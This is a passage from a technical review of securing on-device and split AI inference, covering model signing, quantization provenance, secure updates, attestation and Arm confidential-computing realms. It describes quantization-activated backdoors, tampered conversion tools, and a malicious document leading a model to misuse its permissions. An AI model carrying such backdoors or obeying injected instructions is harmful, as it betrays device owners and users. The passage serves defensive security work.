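| Noise, variance 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% of returned tokens correct | 3.6% | Answers become useless |
| Noise plus training to limit leakage (NoPeek) | ResNet-50, stage 1 | 71.3% of images classified correctly | 62.2% | Not reported |
| Removing some channels (DISCO) | ConvNeXt | Object-outline score of 65.9 | 60.2 | Accuracy falls by 2.0 points |
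| Heavy JPEG compression | ConvNeXt | Object-outline score of 65.9 | 37.7 | Accuracy falls by 0.8 points |

The language-model results come from Fan and Wang, the ResNet-50 results from Ren and colleagues, and the ConvNeXt results from Perera and colleagues. The object-outline score measures how well another vision model can outline objects in the recovered images.

Plain noise has a narrow useful range, if any. Fan and Wang also propose choosing the noise for each input to disrupt reconstruction as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. In their printed example, the strongest setting made the reconstruction unreadable, and the model still answered the question. This is promising, but one example is weak evidence, and the device has to do extra calculations for every prompt.

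In the ConvNeXt test, ordinary compression hid more of the image than the purpose-built privacy defence and reduced accuracy less. It also shortens the upload. The comparison covers one setting of each method on one network, so it doesn't show that compression is better in general, but it suggests that anyone proposing a privacy defence should compare it with sending less data.

A defence can also look stronger than it is if the attack doesn't account for it. At its strongest setting, DISCO cut DRAG's similarity score to 0.08 after CLIP's last layer. Lei and colleagues then noticed that the channels DISCO removed usually had small values. When they changed the attack to ignore such channels, the score rose to 0.46.

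Leggio and colleagues retrained their attack against their own defence. They removed the position information from the device's part of a vision transformer and retrained that part, one block at a time, to give the same final answers as before, leaving the server's part unchanged. Combined with shuffling, this kept SARA's similarity score below 0.4 at every split point on the standard transformer, with a small loss of accuracy. A stronger version also trained the device's layers to mislead a position finder. It lowered the score to between 0.21 and 0.29, but reduced the standard transformer's accuracy by another 6 to 13 percentage points.

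Deeper splits take more time and memory on the local device. On Cunningham's graphics card, each extra local layer added about 3 milliseconds per token, much less than the network delay. On a phone, the added delay would probably be longer, and the weights of those layers would have to fit in the phone's memory.

### Wrong answers and forced offloading

Most of these attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, which runs f2 correctly while trying to learn about the input. A dishonest server can return any answer. It could replace f2 with a model that is cheaper to run, or give wrong answers to only one customer. A signature on the device's firmware doesn't cover software on the server. Encryption with integrity checks reveals changes a relay makes to messages, but not wrong answers from the server itself.

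The device could recalculate a random sample of answers, provided that it can store and run the whole model. If the server falsifies 1% of answers, checking 100 of them will reveal at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The comparison has to allow for harmless rounding differences between chips, and it would probably miss an attack that affects only one rare input. A device that uses a server because the model doesn't fit on the device can't make the comparison at all. Cunningham mentions two alternatives: cryptographic proof that the server calculated correctly, and sending the same request to several providers. Using two providers roughly doubles the server cost and gives a second company the activations.

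A server or network failure can also leave the device without an answer. A small local model is a useful fallback, and some systems already have one in the form of an early exit, a small classifier attached partway through the neural network. If the classifier's confidence is high enough, the device uses its answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the device sends its activations to the server.

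An attacker who can influence the input can exploit this arrangement. DeepSloth, published by Hong, Kaya and colleagues in 2021, alters images slightly so that no early exit gives a confident prediction. It uses the same gradient methods as ordinary adversarial attacks, but to even out the scores across classes rather than cause a wrong answer. It removed 90 to 100% of the savings from early exits and, in a simulated split between device and cloud, made inference 1.5 to 5 times slower.

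Suppose a camera processes 80% of its images locally in 20 milliseconds each and offloads the rest, which take 170 milliseconds each. The average time is 50 milliseconds. If an attacker forces the camera to offload everything, the average rises to 170 milliseconds and the server receives five times as many requests. The camera's radio also uses more power, and the camera sends activations to the server for images it would normally have processed entirely on the device.

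Training on such images gave only limited protection in the 2021 experiments. A simpler precaution is to limit how many requests a device can offload per minute and use the local answer once it reaches the limit. This protects the battery and the server, but the device will make more mistakes on naturally difficult images.

### Sending everything to a server that the device can check

Alternatively, the device can send the server the whole request, but only after checking what software the server runs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, does this for requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers. Google and Meta announced similar services in 2025.

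Apple publishes the software for its servers and records each release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestation from the servers and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. Apple says the servers delete the request after answering it and that its staff cannot log in and read it.

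Trusted execution environments protect against some things that split inference doesn't. If the system works as described, a curious employee can't save the data and run an inversion attack on it later. They also avoid a network round trip for every token. Cunningham estimates that they make inference two to three times slower, compared with three to five times for his split system. These are rough estimates for different designs, but they give little reason to choose split inference for speed.

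The user still has to trust Apple. The request is readable inside the server while the model processes it, so a flaw in the published software could expose it. Apple also designs the chips and controls the keys behind the attestation, which outsiders can't inspect as easily as software. The public log helps only if independent researchers examine the releases.

A developer can combine the two approaches by running f2 on a server that the device can check, but all of f2 has to stay inside the protected area. Dong and colleagues describe systems that keep only part of the model in a protected area and pass the activations to ordinary hardware, which runs the rest. Whoever controls that hardware can attempt the same inversion attacks as the operator of an ordinary split-inference server.

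## Signing models and carrying the signature through conversion and update

A device that runs a model itself needs to check the model file, much as Apple's phones can check what software a server runs before sending it a request. A digital signature can provide that check, but it is valid for only one exact sequence of bytes, and the file changes at almost every step between training and the device.

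### What a signature covers

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so two people can check that they have the same model by comparing 64 digits instead of the whole files. A hash alone doesn't stop an attacker, because someone who can replace the model on a download page can also replace the hash posted next to it.

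To prevent that, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. A signing program combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. An attacker can calculate the hash of an altered model but cannot sign that hash without the private key.

A model often consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a vocabulary. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing these files together. The signing program hashes every file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the signed manifest as a separate file, so the model's files don't change. To verify the model,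 a user's program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

Anyone who steals a private key can use it to sign anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by using keys only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a developer or an automated training job first proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a signing key. The signature and certificate go into a public append-only log, like the one Apple keeps for its server software.

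Whoever verifies the model must specify which identity should have signed it. A successful check shows that this identity signed these exact files and that the log records the signing. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign a malicious model, but the developer will be able to see the entry in the log. This helps only if someone watches the log, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to do.

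The user also has to know which identity is the right one, because an impostor can sign a model with a genuine account that has a similar name. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) is too optimistic when it suggests that signing ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* page calls this an experimental feature that may change. Google's Kaggle repository built a prototype in 2025 that signed models automatically when their owners uploaded them. The signing software was still labeled "alpha" in October 2025.

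NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, after any optimization. In its worked example, NVIDIA had already pruned DashCamNet and exported it to ONNX, so the signature covers the exported file rather than the original checkpoint. But a developer who quantizes that file or compiles it for a particular chip creates a new file that NVIDIA has not signed.

### Linking the quantized file to its source

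Suppose a developer signs the 312 kB checkpoint of the small MLPerf Tiny classifier and a contractor converts it into a 96 KB .tflite file. The developer's signature is still valid for the checkpoint, but it can't be used to check the .tflite file because that file has a different hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore tells producers to sign again after every transformation, including quantization.

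A second signature alone shows only that the contractor released the .tflite file. The contractor could have converted a different checkpoint. To link the two files, the contractor has to sign a statement about how one became the other. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* provides a general format for such statements, in which a "subject" identifies the finished file by its hash and a "predicate" contains the claims about it. For the classifier, the statement might contain the following (the names and shortened hashes are invented).

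| Entry | Example | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output hash | classifier.tflite, b71e… | Confirm that the statement is about this file |
| Source hash | checkpoint, 4c02… | Match it to the checkpoint the developer signed |
| Converter | Name, version 2.4.1, program hash 90ad… | Obtain the same tool |
| Calibration data | 200 images in a fixed order, e35f… | Confirm that nobody swapped the images |
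| Settings | 8-bit weights and activations, random seed 17 | Run the tool in the same way |
| Environment | Operating system, processor type, library versions | Recreate the conditions |
| Signer | The contractor's build service | Decide whether to believe the statement |

Such a signed statement is a provenance record. SLSA's *Software attestations* calls it a software attestation and warns against confusing it with a device's attestation of its own state.

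Existing standards leave out some of these entries. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined several specifications and found none that requires a record to name the calibration data as an input to quantization. For GGUF files, that input is often an "imatrix", a file of importance values that influences how the k-quant methods round each weight. Including the imatrix in a signed repository doesn't prove that the quantized file was made with it. One draft standard records hashes of the source, the output and the quantization tool, but the tool's hash only identifies a program, and someone with a different computer can't use it to build an equivalent one.

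### Repeating the conversion

The contractor's statement could be false, but a second party can test it by fetching the inputs, checking their hashes, running the same converter with the same settings and hashing the result. If the new hash is also b71e…, the contractor's file is what that converter produces from the signed checkpoint. Independent volunteers already check ordinary software this way through "reproducible builds", recompiling a program and comparing it bit by bit with the published version.

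This would catch several of the attacks described earlier if the second party uses a clean copy of the tool. The tampered quantizer in the QURA attack rounds some weights differently from a clean one, so the hashes would differ. Childress and colleagues cite forensic scans of harmless networks that acquired hidden branches only when a tampered exporter saved the networks, and a clean exporter would not add those branches. If both parties download the same tampered tool, their hashes will match and the comparison will not reveal the tampering.

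A conversion that nobody tampered with may also fail to match. The converter may write the date into the file, or processor cores may finish in a different order and store the layers differently. A cloud service may have upgraded its converter since the first run. Mismatches from the calibration step are harder to fix because it runs the network in floating point, where the order of additions affects the result.

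Suppose the largest activation in one layer is 25.5 on the contractor's computer and 25.500002 on the checker's. With 255 steps, the scale is 0.1 in one file and about 0.100000007 in the other. The two models will behave almost identically, but their hashes will be completely different. Different computers should agree on the scales of the 8-bit weights, because the converter finds each one by dividing the largest weight by 127, without adding up long lists of numbers. K-quants are harder to repeat because their search for a good scale sums errors over many weights.

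A developer can remove most of this variation by fixing the random seed, leaving out dates, and calibrating on one type of processor with a set number of threads. Tools such as diffoscope show where two files differ, which helps find the remaining causes. This is worth the effort because people would learn to ignore mismatches if false alarms were frequent. The alternative is to accept small differences, and the draft standard that records hashes also records an error tolerance for each layer. However, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that an attacker can make a targeted change small enough to stay within such limits.

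The second party also needs the source model and the calibration images. This is easy for a public model, but a company with a secret model, or with calibration images from customers' homes, would have to give an auditor access to them. Publishing only their hashes still has some use, because the company can't later substitute different images without detection.

The developer can then write a similar statement for the firmware, listing the .tflite file, the runtime and the C compiler. The microcontroller needs to check only the final signature, while the developer or an auditor keeps these records.

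### Secure boot and the update manifest

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rates attacks on model updates 7.5 out of 10 for severity, the joint highest of the 11 attack types it scores. A device has to reject an unauthorized update when it arrives and detect whether someone has changed its flash memory by another route.

Secure boot checks for changes to flash. At the factory, the maker stores a public key, or its hash, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the device starts, a small program in permanent memory runs first and uses this key to check the signature on the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the firmware, which includes the classifier. If a check fails, the device does not run that code.

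For updates, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has been developing a format called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the format. A SUIT manifest is a short signed file that identifies the devices an update is for, where to get it, its expected hash and the steps to install it. The format is nearly finished, but by September 2026 the draft had spent 554 days in the publication queue, waiting for another document it refers to, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page. Some software already uses earlier drafts.

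When a manifest arrives at a parking sensor, the sensor verifies its signature before reading anything else in it. Otherwise, an attacker could exploit a flaw in the code that reads manifests, much as an attacker can use a malformed model to exploit a runtime. The sensor then checks that the update is for its make and model, downloads the firmware, installs it and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. An attacker who controls the update server can withhold the update but can't alter it unnoticed.

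A manifest can also treat the model and the runtime as separate components. This saves bandwidth when only the model changes, but a new model may need an operation that the old runtime lacks, so the draft lets a maker define a set of components that must change together. Signatures don't keep the model secret, and a companion draft covers encryption.

### Old versions and failed updates

Old firmware still has a valid signature, so if version 5 has a known flaw, an attacker could send it to a sensor that runs version 7. SUIT prevents this rollback with a sequence number that the maker raises with every release. The device must reject any manifest with a number lower than its current one, so it needs to store that number where an attacker can't reduce it.

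Rollback protection can conflict with recovery. If version 8 crashes, the device may need version 7 to keep working. The SUIT draft allows a device to fall back to the next most recent valid version if the maker's policy permits. An attacker who can make version 8 fail could then exploit a flaw that version 8 was supposed to fix. One compromise is to keep version 7 available until version 8 has started and passed a self-test, and then raise the minimum version number.

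The device also has to survive a power cut during an update. A common solution is to divide the flash memory into two slots, A and B. The sensor runs from A while it writes the new version to B, and switches only after checking B. If the power fails during the write, A is still intact. This requires space for two copies of everything. The classifier's 96 KB file, a 16 KB runtime core and about 52 KB for a small operating system with secure updates add up to roughly 165 KB, so two copies take about 330 KB before the application's own code. That fits in 1 MB of flash. A device with less space can instead keep a small recovery program, or a journal of completed steps so it can resume where it stopped.

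Devices that harvest their own energy may lose power many times during one update. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two methods of updating them. One, FLoRa, has to assemble a whole block of code in RAM and start again after each interruption. In a test with a 10-millifarad capacitor, FLoRa never finished, while a bootloader that saved its progress completed the update in about 1,350 milliseconds. The bootloader applies many small updates, so restarting the device after each one would waste much of the energy.

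### What signature checks cost a microcontroller

In *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices*, Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues (2021) measured SUIT on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller with 256 kB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. The whole firmware, including the operating system, took 52.5 kB of flash, less than 15% of it for cryptography. The manifest, including a 64-byte signature, added 483 bytes to the download.

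They also compared ordinary signatures, which quantum computers could one day forge, with types designed to resist such forgery. This resistance matters for devices that may stay in use for more than a decade.

| Signature type | Signature size | Program size | Time to verify | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, compact version | 64 bytes | 5.1 kB | 1,953 ms | 1.3 kB |
| Ed25519, fast version | 64 bytes | 13.9 kB | 40 ms | 1.9 kB |
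| LMS (quantum-resistant) | 4,756 bytes | 12.9 kB | 123 ms | 1.6 kB |
| Falcon (quantum-resistant) | 666 bytes | 57.6 kB | 15 ms | 4.7 kB |
| Dilithium (quantum-resistant) | 2,420 bytes | 11.7 kB | 53 ms | 36.1 kB |

Even a two-second signature check adds little delay to an occasional update. Sending 50 kB over a low-power radio takes 30 to 60 seconds, so the 96 KB classifier would take one to two minutes. The delay matters more when a device checks the signature at every start. For a sensor that restarts every hour, verification would take 47 seconds a day with the compact version of Ed25519, but only one second with the fast version. Moran and colleagues allow the bootloader to verify the signature once, then add its own secret-key checksum and check that at later starts, as long as it can protect the key.

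None of the quantum-resistant signature types is best on every measure. Falcon verifies quickly, but its code is larger than the rest of the firmware. Banegas and colleagues preferred LMS for small updates that include the cryptographic code, and Falcon for those that don't. SUIT allows several signatures on one manifest, so a manufacturer can introduce a new signature type while older devices continue to check the old one.

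### When someone steals the signing key

A thief who obtains the only signing key that a device trusts can pass every check described so far. The thief can sign malicious firmware with a higher sequence number, and the device will install it. Using the highest possible number also makes the device reject all later updates from its real maker. The maker may be unable to replace the public key remotely if it is in permanent memory.

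The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing authority among several keys. One key signs the list of approved files and their hashes. Another signs a snapshot that fixes which lists belong together, and a third signs a timestamp that expires quickly. The maker keeps the root keys offline and uses them only to specify which other keys are valid. The maker can require several people, such as three out of five, to sign a change of keys.

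A thief who steals only the timestamp key from an online server can hide new releases for a while but cannot approve a malicious file. To deliver one, the thief needs the file-list, snapshot and timestamp keys. If all three are stolen, the maker uses the root keys to publish new ones, and devices that receive them stop trusting the stolen keys. Those devices also discard the old snapshot and timestamp records, so the thief can't lock them out of later updates with an enormous version number. Because the timestamp expires, a device with a reliable clock can tell when someone is blocking its updates.

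TUF can't clean a device that has already installed the thief's firmware, since that firmware can ignore the new keys. It doesn't help if the thief steals enough root keys, either. Devices using TUF must also download and check more files and keep track of time, which is a burden for a small sensor. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, therefore lets small controllers do a reduced check while a more powerful computer in the car does the full one.

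### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires some of this work for most connected hardware and software products. The standards body BSI summarizes the main obligation as dealing with vulnerabilities and providing security updates. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

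The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through a single EU platform, on this schedule:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
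| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

According to TechTarget, a vulnerability is actively exploited if attackers have used it in a real attack. A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated, like most of those in the ExecuTorch audit, would not trigger the duty. Severe incidents include those that introduce malicious code into a product, but it is less clear whether a backdoor in a model's weights counts as malicious code.

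According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Act's requirements, other than the reporting duty, unless the maker substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty applies even after the maker has stopped supporting a product. The maker of a parking sensor sold in 2024 must therefore report a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the Act may not oblige it to supply a fix. Manufacturers don't have to search all their old products for problems. For newer products, the duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts for the support period.

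### Malicious source models still pass

A malicious source model that is converted honestly and signed passes every check described here. For example, a publisher signs a source model containing a quantization-activated backdoor, using a real identity. The contractor converts it with an unmodified tool and signs an accurate statement, and a second party repeats the conversion and gets the same hash. The developer signs the firmware, the sensor accepts its sequence number, and secure boot starts it. The quantized model then misbehaves as the publisher intended. A perfectly repeatable conversion also helps the attacker, because it makes every rounded weight predictable.

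Google (2025) recommends signing with a similar condition, that users can trust a signed model only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. CoSAI also states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can add signed claims about test results, but an accurate score for the source model may not hold for the quantized one.

Signed records are still useful after someone discovers the backdoor. The developer can search them for the source model's hash, find every .tflite file and firmware version made from that model, and send a signed replacement to the affected devices. Without those records, the developer might not know which products contain the model.

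## Releasing a model only to a device that can prove its state

Signatures let a device check a model before running it. The model's owner may also want to check the device, because a phone with a compromised operating system can copy any model it decrypts. In attestation, the device sends signed evidence about its hardware and software, and the owner releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only if the evidence is acceptable. Apple's phones check Apple's cloud servers in a similar way, but an edge device, unlike those servers, may belong to the person who wants to copy the model.

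### From start-up to key release

A camera might store an encrypted face-recognition model in its flash memory while its maker keeps the decryption key on a server. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's general description of attestation, gives this kind of model protection as a typical use.

When the camera starts, a program in permanent memory hashes the bootloader and stores the result where the bootloader can't change it. It then starts the bootloader, which hashes the operating system before starting it. These hashes are called measurements. Each program measures the next one because a malicious program could report a false hash of itself. Secure boot stops an altered program from starting, whereas measurement only records what started and lets the server decide whether to release the model.

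The camera then requests the model key, and the server replies with a nonce, a random number used only once. A protected part of the camera's chip combines the nonce with the measurements and signs them with a private attestation key. Either the factory installs this key or the chip generates it, and ordinary software on the camera cannot read it.

A verifier, which the camera maker or another company can run, checks the signature and the nonce and compares the measurements with a list of acceptable ones. It should also check that the chip is not in a debugging mode that could expose its secrets. If every check passes, the server encrypts the model key so that only the protected part of the camera can read it, then sends it.

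Without the nonce, an attacker could record the camera's evidence on Monday, install malicious software on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. The signature would still be valid. With a nonce, the old evidence contains the wrong number, so the server rejects it. The attacker also can't collect evidence for every possible nonce in advance. *RFC 9783*, which specifies an evidence format for Arm devices, requires a nonce of at least 32 bytes, which allows at least 2^256 possible values.

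A nonce shows only that the camera signed the evidence recently. The measurements themselves date from start-up, which may have been months ago.

The maker must also keep the list of acceptable measurements up to date. Every software update produces new hashes, and if the maker forgets to add them, it will lock out its customers. The maker can also remove the hashes of a version with a known flaw, so devices must install the fix before they receive the key again.

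### Running a model inside an Arm realm

Checking the device achieves little if its operating system can read the model after decryption, so the model has to run in a trusted execution environment. Most Arm phones have one, called TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world. Phone makers restrict what runs in the secure world, partly because code there can also read the normal world's memory. One common version offers only 32 megabytes of memory.

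Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds realms, which are virtual machines whose memory the device's main operating system cannot read. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. The hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, can give a realm memory and processor time or take them away, but the hardware stops it from reading the realm's data. According to *RealmEye* (2026), the processor also encrypts this data on its way to the memory chips.

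Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, built a prototype that runs whole models in realms. It works as follows:

1. An app on the device downloads a public realm image, which contains an operating system and inference software but no model. A third party that both sides trust has checked this image.
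2. The device creates the realm. A small firmware program, the Realm Management Monitor, measures its initial contents, and the hypervisor can no longer add anything to them.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the model's provider.
4. The realm obtains an attestation report from the firmware and sends it to the provider.
5. If the report is acceptable, the provider sends the model over the same connection. The connection ends inside the realm, so the main operating system sees only encrypted data.
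6. The realm signals that the model is ready.
7. The app writes inputs to a shared folder and reads the model's answers there.
8. The realm asks the provider for updates from time to time.

The provider can also build limits into the image, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of answers, after which the realm shuts down. Islet, a Samsung project, has demonstrated a similar process on Android with a TensorFlow Lite model that answers questions about text.

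The prototype hides the weights from the device's owner and from malware in the main operating system, but that malware can still read the user's data because the inputs and answers pass through the normal world. The malware could also give the model a false image.

Earlier systems used less protected memory by putting only some of a model's layers in the trusted area. Abdollahi and colleagues rejected this approach because other researchers had shown that the layers left outside it, combined with public models and data, could reveal private information.

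### The overhead in simulation

Abdollahi and colleagues had no CCA hardware, so they used Arm's simulator. It counts the instructions a processor would execute, but it can't give reliable times because it doesn't model memory delays accurately. They ran eight models in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine, with 25 inferences for each combination. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Model size | Memory for the virtual machine | Instructions, ordinary | Instructions, realm | Increase |
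|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1, images | 16 MB | 400 MB | 289 million | 352 million | 22% |
| VGG, speech | 261 MB | 3,650 MB | 5,718 million | 6,713 million | 17% |
| GPT-2 Large, text | 898 MB | 1,800 MB | 62,156 million | 76,412 million | 23% |
| TinyLlama, text | 1,169 MB | 2,000 MB | 81,906 million | 97,433 million | 19% |

The paper reports a range of 17 to 22%, apparently because it rounds down. That is much lower than in *GuaranTEE* (2024), which needed 1.7 times as many instructions as an ordinary virtual machine. The prototype follows the design of that earlier system.

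The model does almost the same work in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. The extra instructions come from interruptions, such as when a timer signals the operating system to switch tasks. In an ordinary virtual machine, these go straight to the hypervisor, but in a realm they go through the Realm Management Monitor first. For one MobileNet classification, the monitor added 41 million instructions, more than the hypervisor and the rest of the firmware together.

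Starting a realm is far more expensive. MobileNet's realm took 7.6 billion instructions to start, compared with 0.8 billion for the ordinary virtual machine. The difference is about as much work as 19 classifications in the realm, so a device should keep the realm running instead of starting one for each picture. In the worst case, starting took 20 times as many instructions as usual. (The paper's text gives a maximum increase of 21,902%, but its table shows 1,902%.)

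In *From Pixels To Agents*, a talk on tests at Samsung, Ozkan and Jeong (2026) reported an overhead of up to 10% for inference. Loading a model took up to 90% longer, and passing messages took up to ten times as long. Reserving the model's memory during system setup removed about 80% of the loading overhead, but only for a single model of known size. The tests ran on emulated hardware, so they don't show how fast a real device would be.

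CCA hardware is reaching data centres first. In *OpenCCA*, a talk given early in the year, Bertschi (2026) said that no CCA hardware was publicly available yet and listed server chips among the first planned products. One of these chips is Cobalt 200, which Microsoft designed for its own cloud. Bertschi's project imitates realms on an older board that costs about $250. Researchers can use it to measure how long operations take on a real processor, but the imitation provides no security.

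Memory may limit phones more than speed does. Ozkan and Jeong say devices offer at most 12 to 16 gigabytes, which the realm has to share with everything else, so only small, heavily quantized language models fit. In *CAEC*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) changed the firmware so that two realms could share one copy of a language model, which reduced the system's memory use by 17 to 44%.

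### How much privacy the realm adds

Abdollahi and colleagues used membership inference to test the benefit of running a model in a realm. In this attack, someone tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A successful attack could reveal, for instance, that a hospital had used a certain patient's scan. The attacker trains a separate classifier on similar data to recognise how models respond to examples they were trained on. The attacker can also use the model's weights if it runs in the normal world, but sees only the label it returns if it runs in a realm.

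The effect varied widely. The attack's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 50.0% for AlexNet, an image classifier, with 100 classes and an attacker who had a quarter as much data as the model's developer. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing if half the examples are members. The attack's accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 85.8% for ResNet18 with 100 classes and an attacker who had as much data as the developer. In three of the 18 comparisons, the attacker did better without the weights.

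The paper reports an average reduction of 8.3 percentage points, but its total for ResNet18 leaves out one test, and the detailed results imply 8.6. Either way, the benefit is modest, because a model's answers reveal a lot about its training data even when its weights are secret.

An attacker can also use a model's answers to copy it. The attack on the MLPerf Tiny classifier trained a substitute on 50,000 images and the labels the classifier returned for them, and a classifier running in a realm would have returned the same labels. Limiting the number of answers would help more against that attack than hiding the weights, but a limit low enough to help would also stop many legitimate products from working.

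### Two questions before release

The pattern that Microsoft published in September 2026 includes two checks before a model, key or private data reaches an edge device. One uses attestation to assess whether the platform is trustworthy. The other uses provenance records to assess whether the model file and other components are trustworthy.

If a camera's maker checks only the platform, an attacker who replaces the model file can make an unmodified camera ignore certain faces. Checking only the file is also insufficient, because the camera may run a genuine model on an altered operating system that copies the decrypted weights or changes the answers. Microsoft therefore requires both checks to pass. It also checks the platform of the computer that built the model file, since a compromised build server could sign a false record.

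Neither check rules out a backdoor in the source model. Even an uncompromised model can do harm if it controls other software, because a malicious document may cause it to misuse its permissions. Microsoft addresses this second risk with a separate program that uses fixed rules to allow or block each action before the model can carry it out.

A device's state can change after it receives the key, so Microsoft treats release as a lease that the device has to renew regularly with fresh evidence of its state. The device loses access if the evidence no longer matches the approved state. With a seven-day lease, a maker who discovers a flaw in a version of the runtime can remove that version from the approved list, and cameras running it then have to update within a week or lose access to the model.

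If the camera measures its software only at start-up, renewal won't detect later changes, because each new piece of evidence contains the same hashes. A maker can require a restart before each renewal so that the camera measures its software again. The format described by Tschofenig and colleagues has an optional field whose value changes at every start, so the verifier can tell whether the device has restarted.

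### Offline devices

An offline device cannot renew its lease, so the maker must choose how long the model can run without renewal. A 30-day lease lets a remote parking sensor work for a month without a network, but it also gives a thief 30 days of access to the model.

Even a 30-day lease is difficult to enforce. Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust an outside one. An attacker who controls the main operating system could stop the outside clock and extend the lease indefinitely. The maker can instead limit the number of answers the model gives. A sensor that classifies one image a minute needs 43,200 answers for 30 days, and a thief who queries it faster will use them up sooner. The device has to keep the count in memory that the thief cannot reset.

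An expired lease also can't retrieve a copy that someone has already made. The lease works only if the software inside the protected area deletes the model and key when it should. Microsoft recommends delaying risky operations until the device can provide acceptable evidence. This is reasonable for a software update but may be impossible for a machine that has to respond immediately.

### Accelerators outside the protected area

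Many phones run models on a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor designed for that purpose. If the NPU is outside the protected area, the device must either expose the model to it or run the model on the slower main processor. In a test reported in *FlexServe* (2026), a language model took 30.06 seconds on the main processor in TrustZone's secure world, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world. That slowdown is much larger than the 20% overhead for a realm.

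Bringing the NPU into the secure world is complicated because its driver is often large and comes from the chip maker. The NPU can also read memory without going through the main processor (direct memory access), so the hardware has to restrict which addresses it can reach. *TZ-LLM* (2025) splits the driver in two. The part in the secure world only launches protected jobs, while the normal world schedules them and sets the NPU's speed. This keeps most of the driver out of the trusted software.

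Basic CCA does not extend a realm's protection to the memory of a separate graphics processor, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026). Arm describes a remedy for Fujitsu's Monaka server chip called device assignment, in which a realm can use an accelerator while hardware limits the memory the accelerator can read. Bertschi demonstrated a realm using the graphics processor of a cheap test board, but the hypervisor could still reach the graphics processor's controls. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product's attestation covers the accelerator as well as the main processor.

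### Physical leaks and undiscovered flaws

Attestation measures software, so it doesn't detect an electromagnetic probe held above the chip. A device that leaks its model's structure through electromagnetic emissions will still produce valid attestation evidence. The realm prototype's threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks. Memory encryption makes it harder to read the model from the memory chips, but it doesn't hide the processor's emissions.

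An attacker who extracts the attestation key can do more damage, because any computer with that key can claim to be an approved device. Birkholz and colleagues say that strong protection requires special hardware that resists attacks such as voltage glitching and opening the chip package. They add that the only real barrier on a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker may be its sturdy housing. Giving each device its own key at least lets the maker revoke an extracted key without disabling the other devices.

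Approved software can also contain undiscovered flaws, as ExecuTorch did before its audit. An attacker who exploited such a flaw inside a realm could read the decrypted model there. The security tools that a host normally uses to inspect virtual machines would not detect the attack because, as *RealmEye* points out, a realm's isolation also blocks those tools.

### What fits on a microcontroller

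Microcontrollers can't run realms because CCA needs a much larger type of Arm processor. The smallest virtual machine in the prototype also had 300 megabytes of memory, nearly 800 times the RAM of the microcontroller board described earlier. Some newer Arm microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, a smaller version of TrustZone that can protect an attestation key and a few security functions from the application, but the Cortex-M4 chips in several of the earlier experiments don't have it.

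Trusted Firmware-M is the reference software for the secure side of these chips. The table shows the total memory used by the software's components, calculated from figures in Trusted Firmware's *Memory footprint distribution by profiles* (2022).

| Version | Flash | RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 48 KB | 19 KB |
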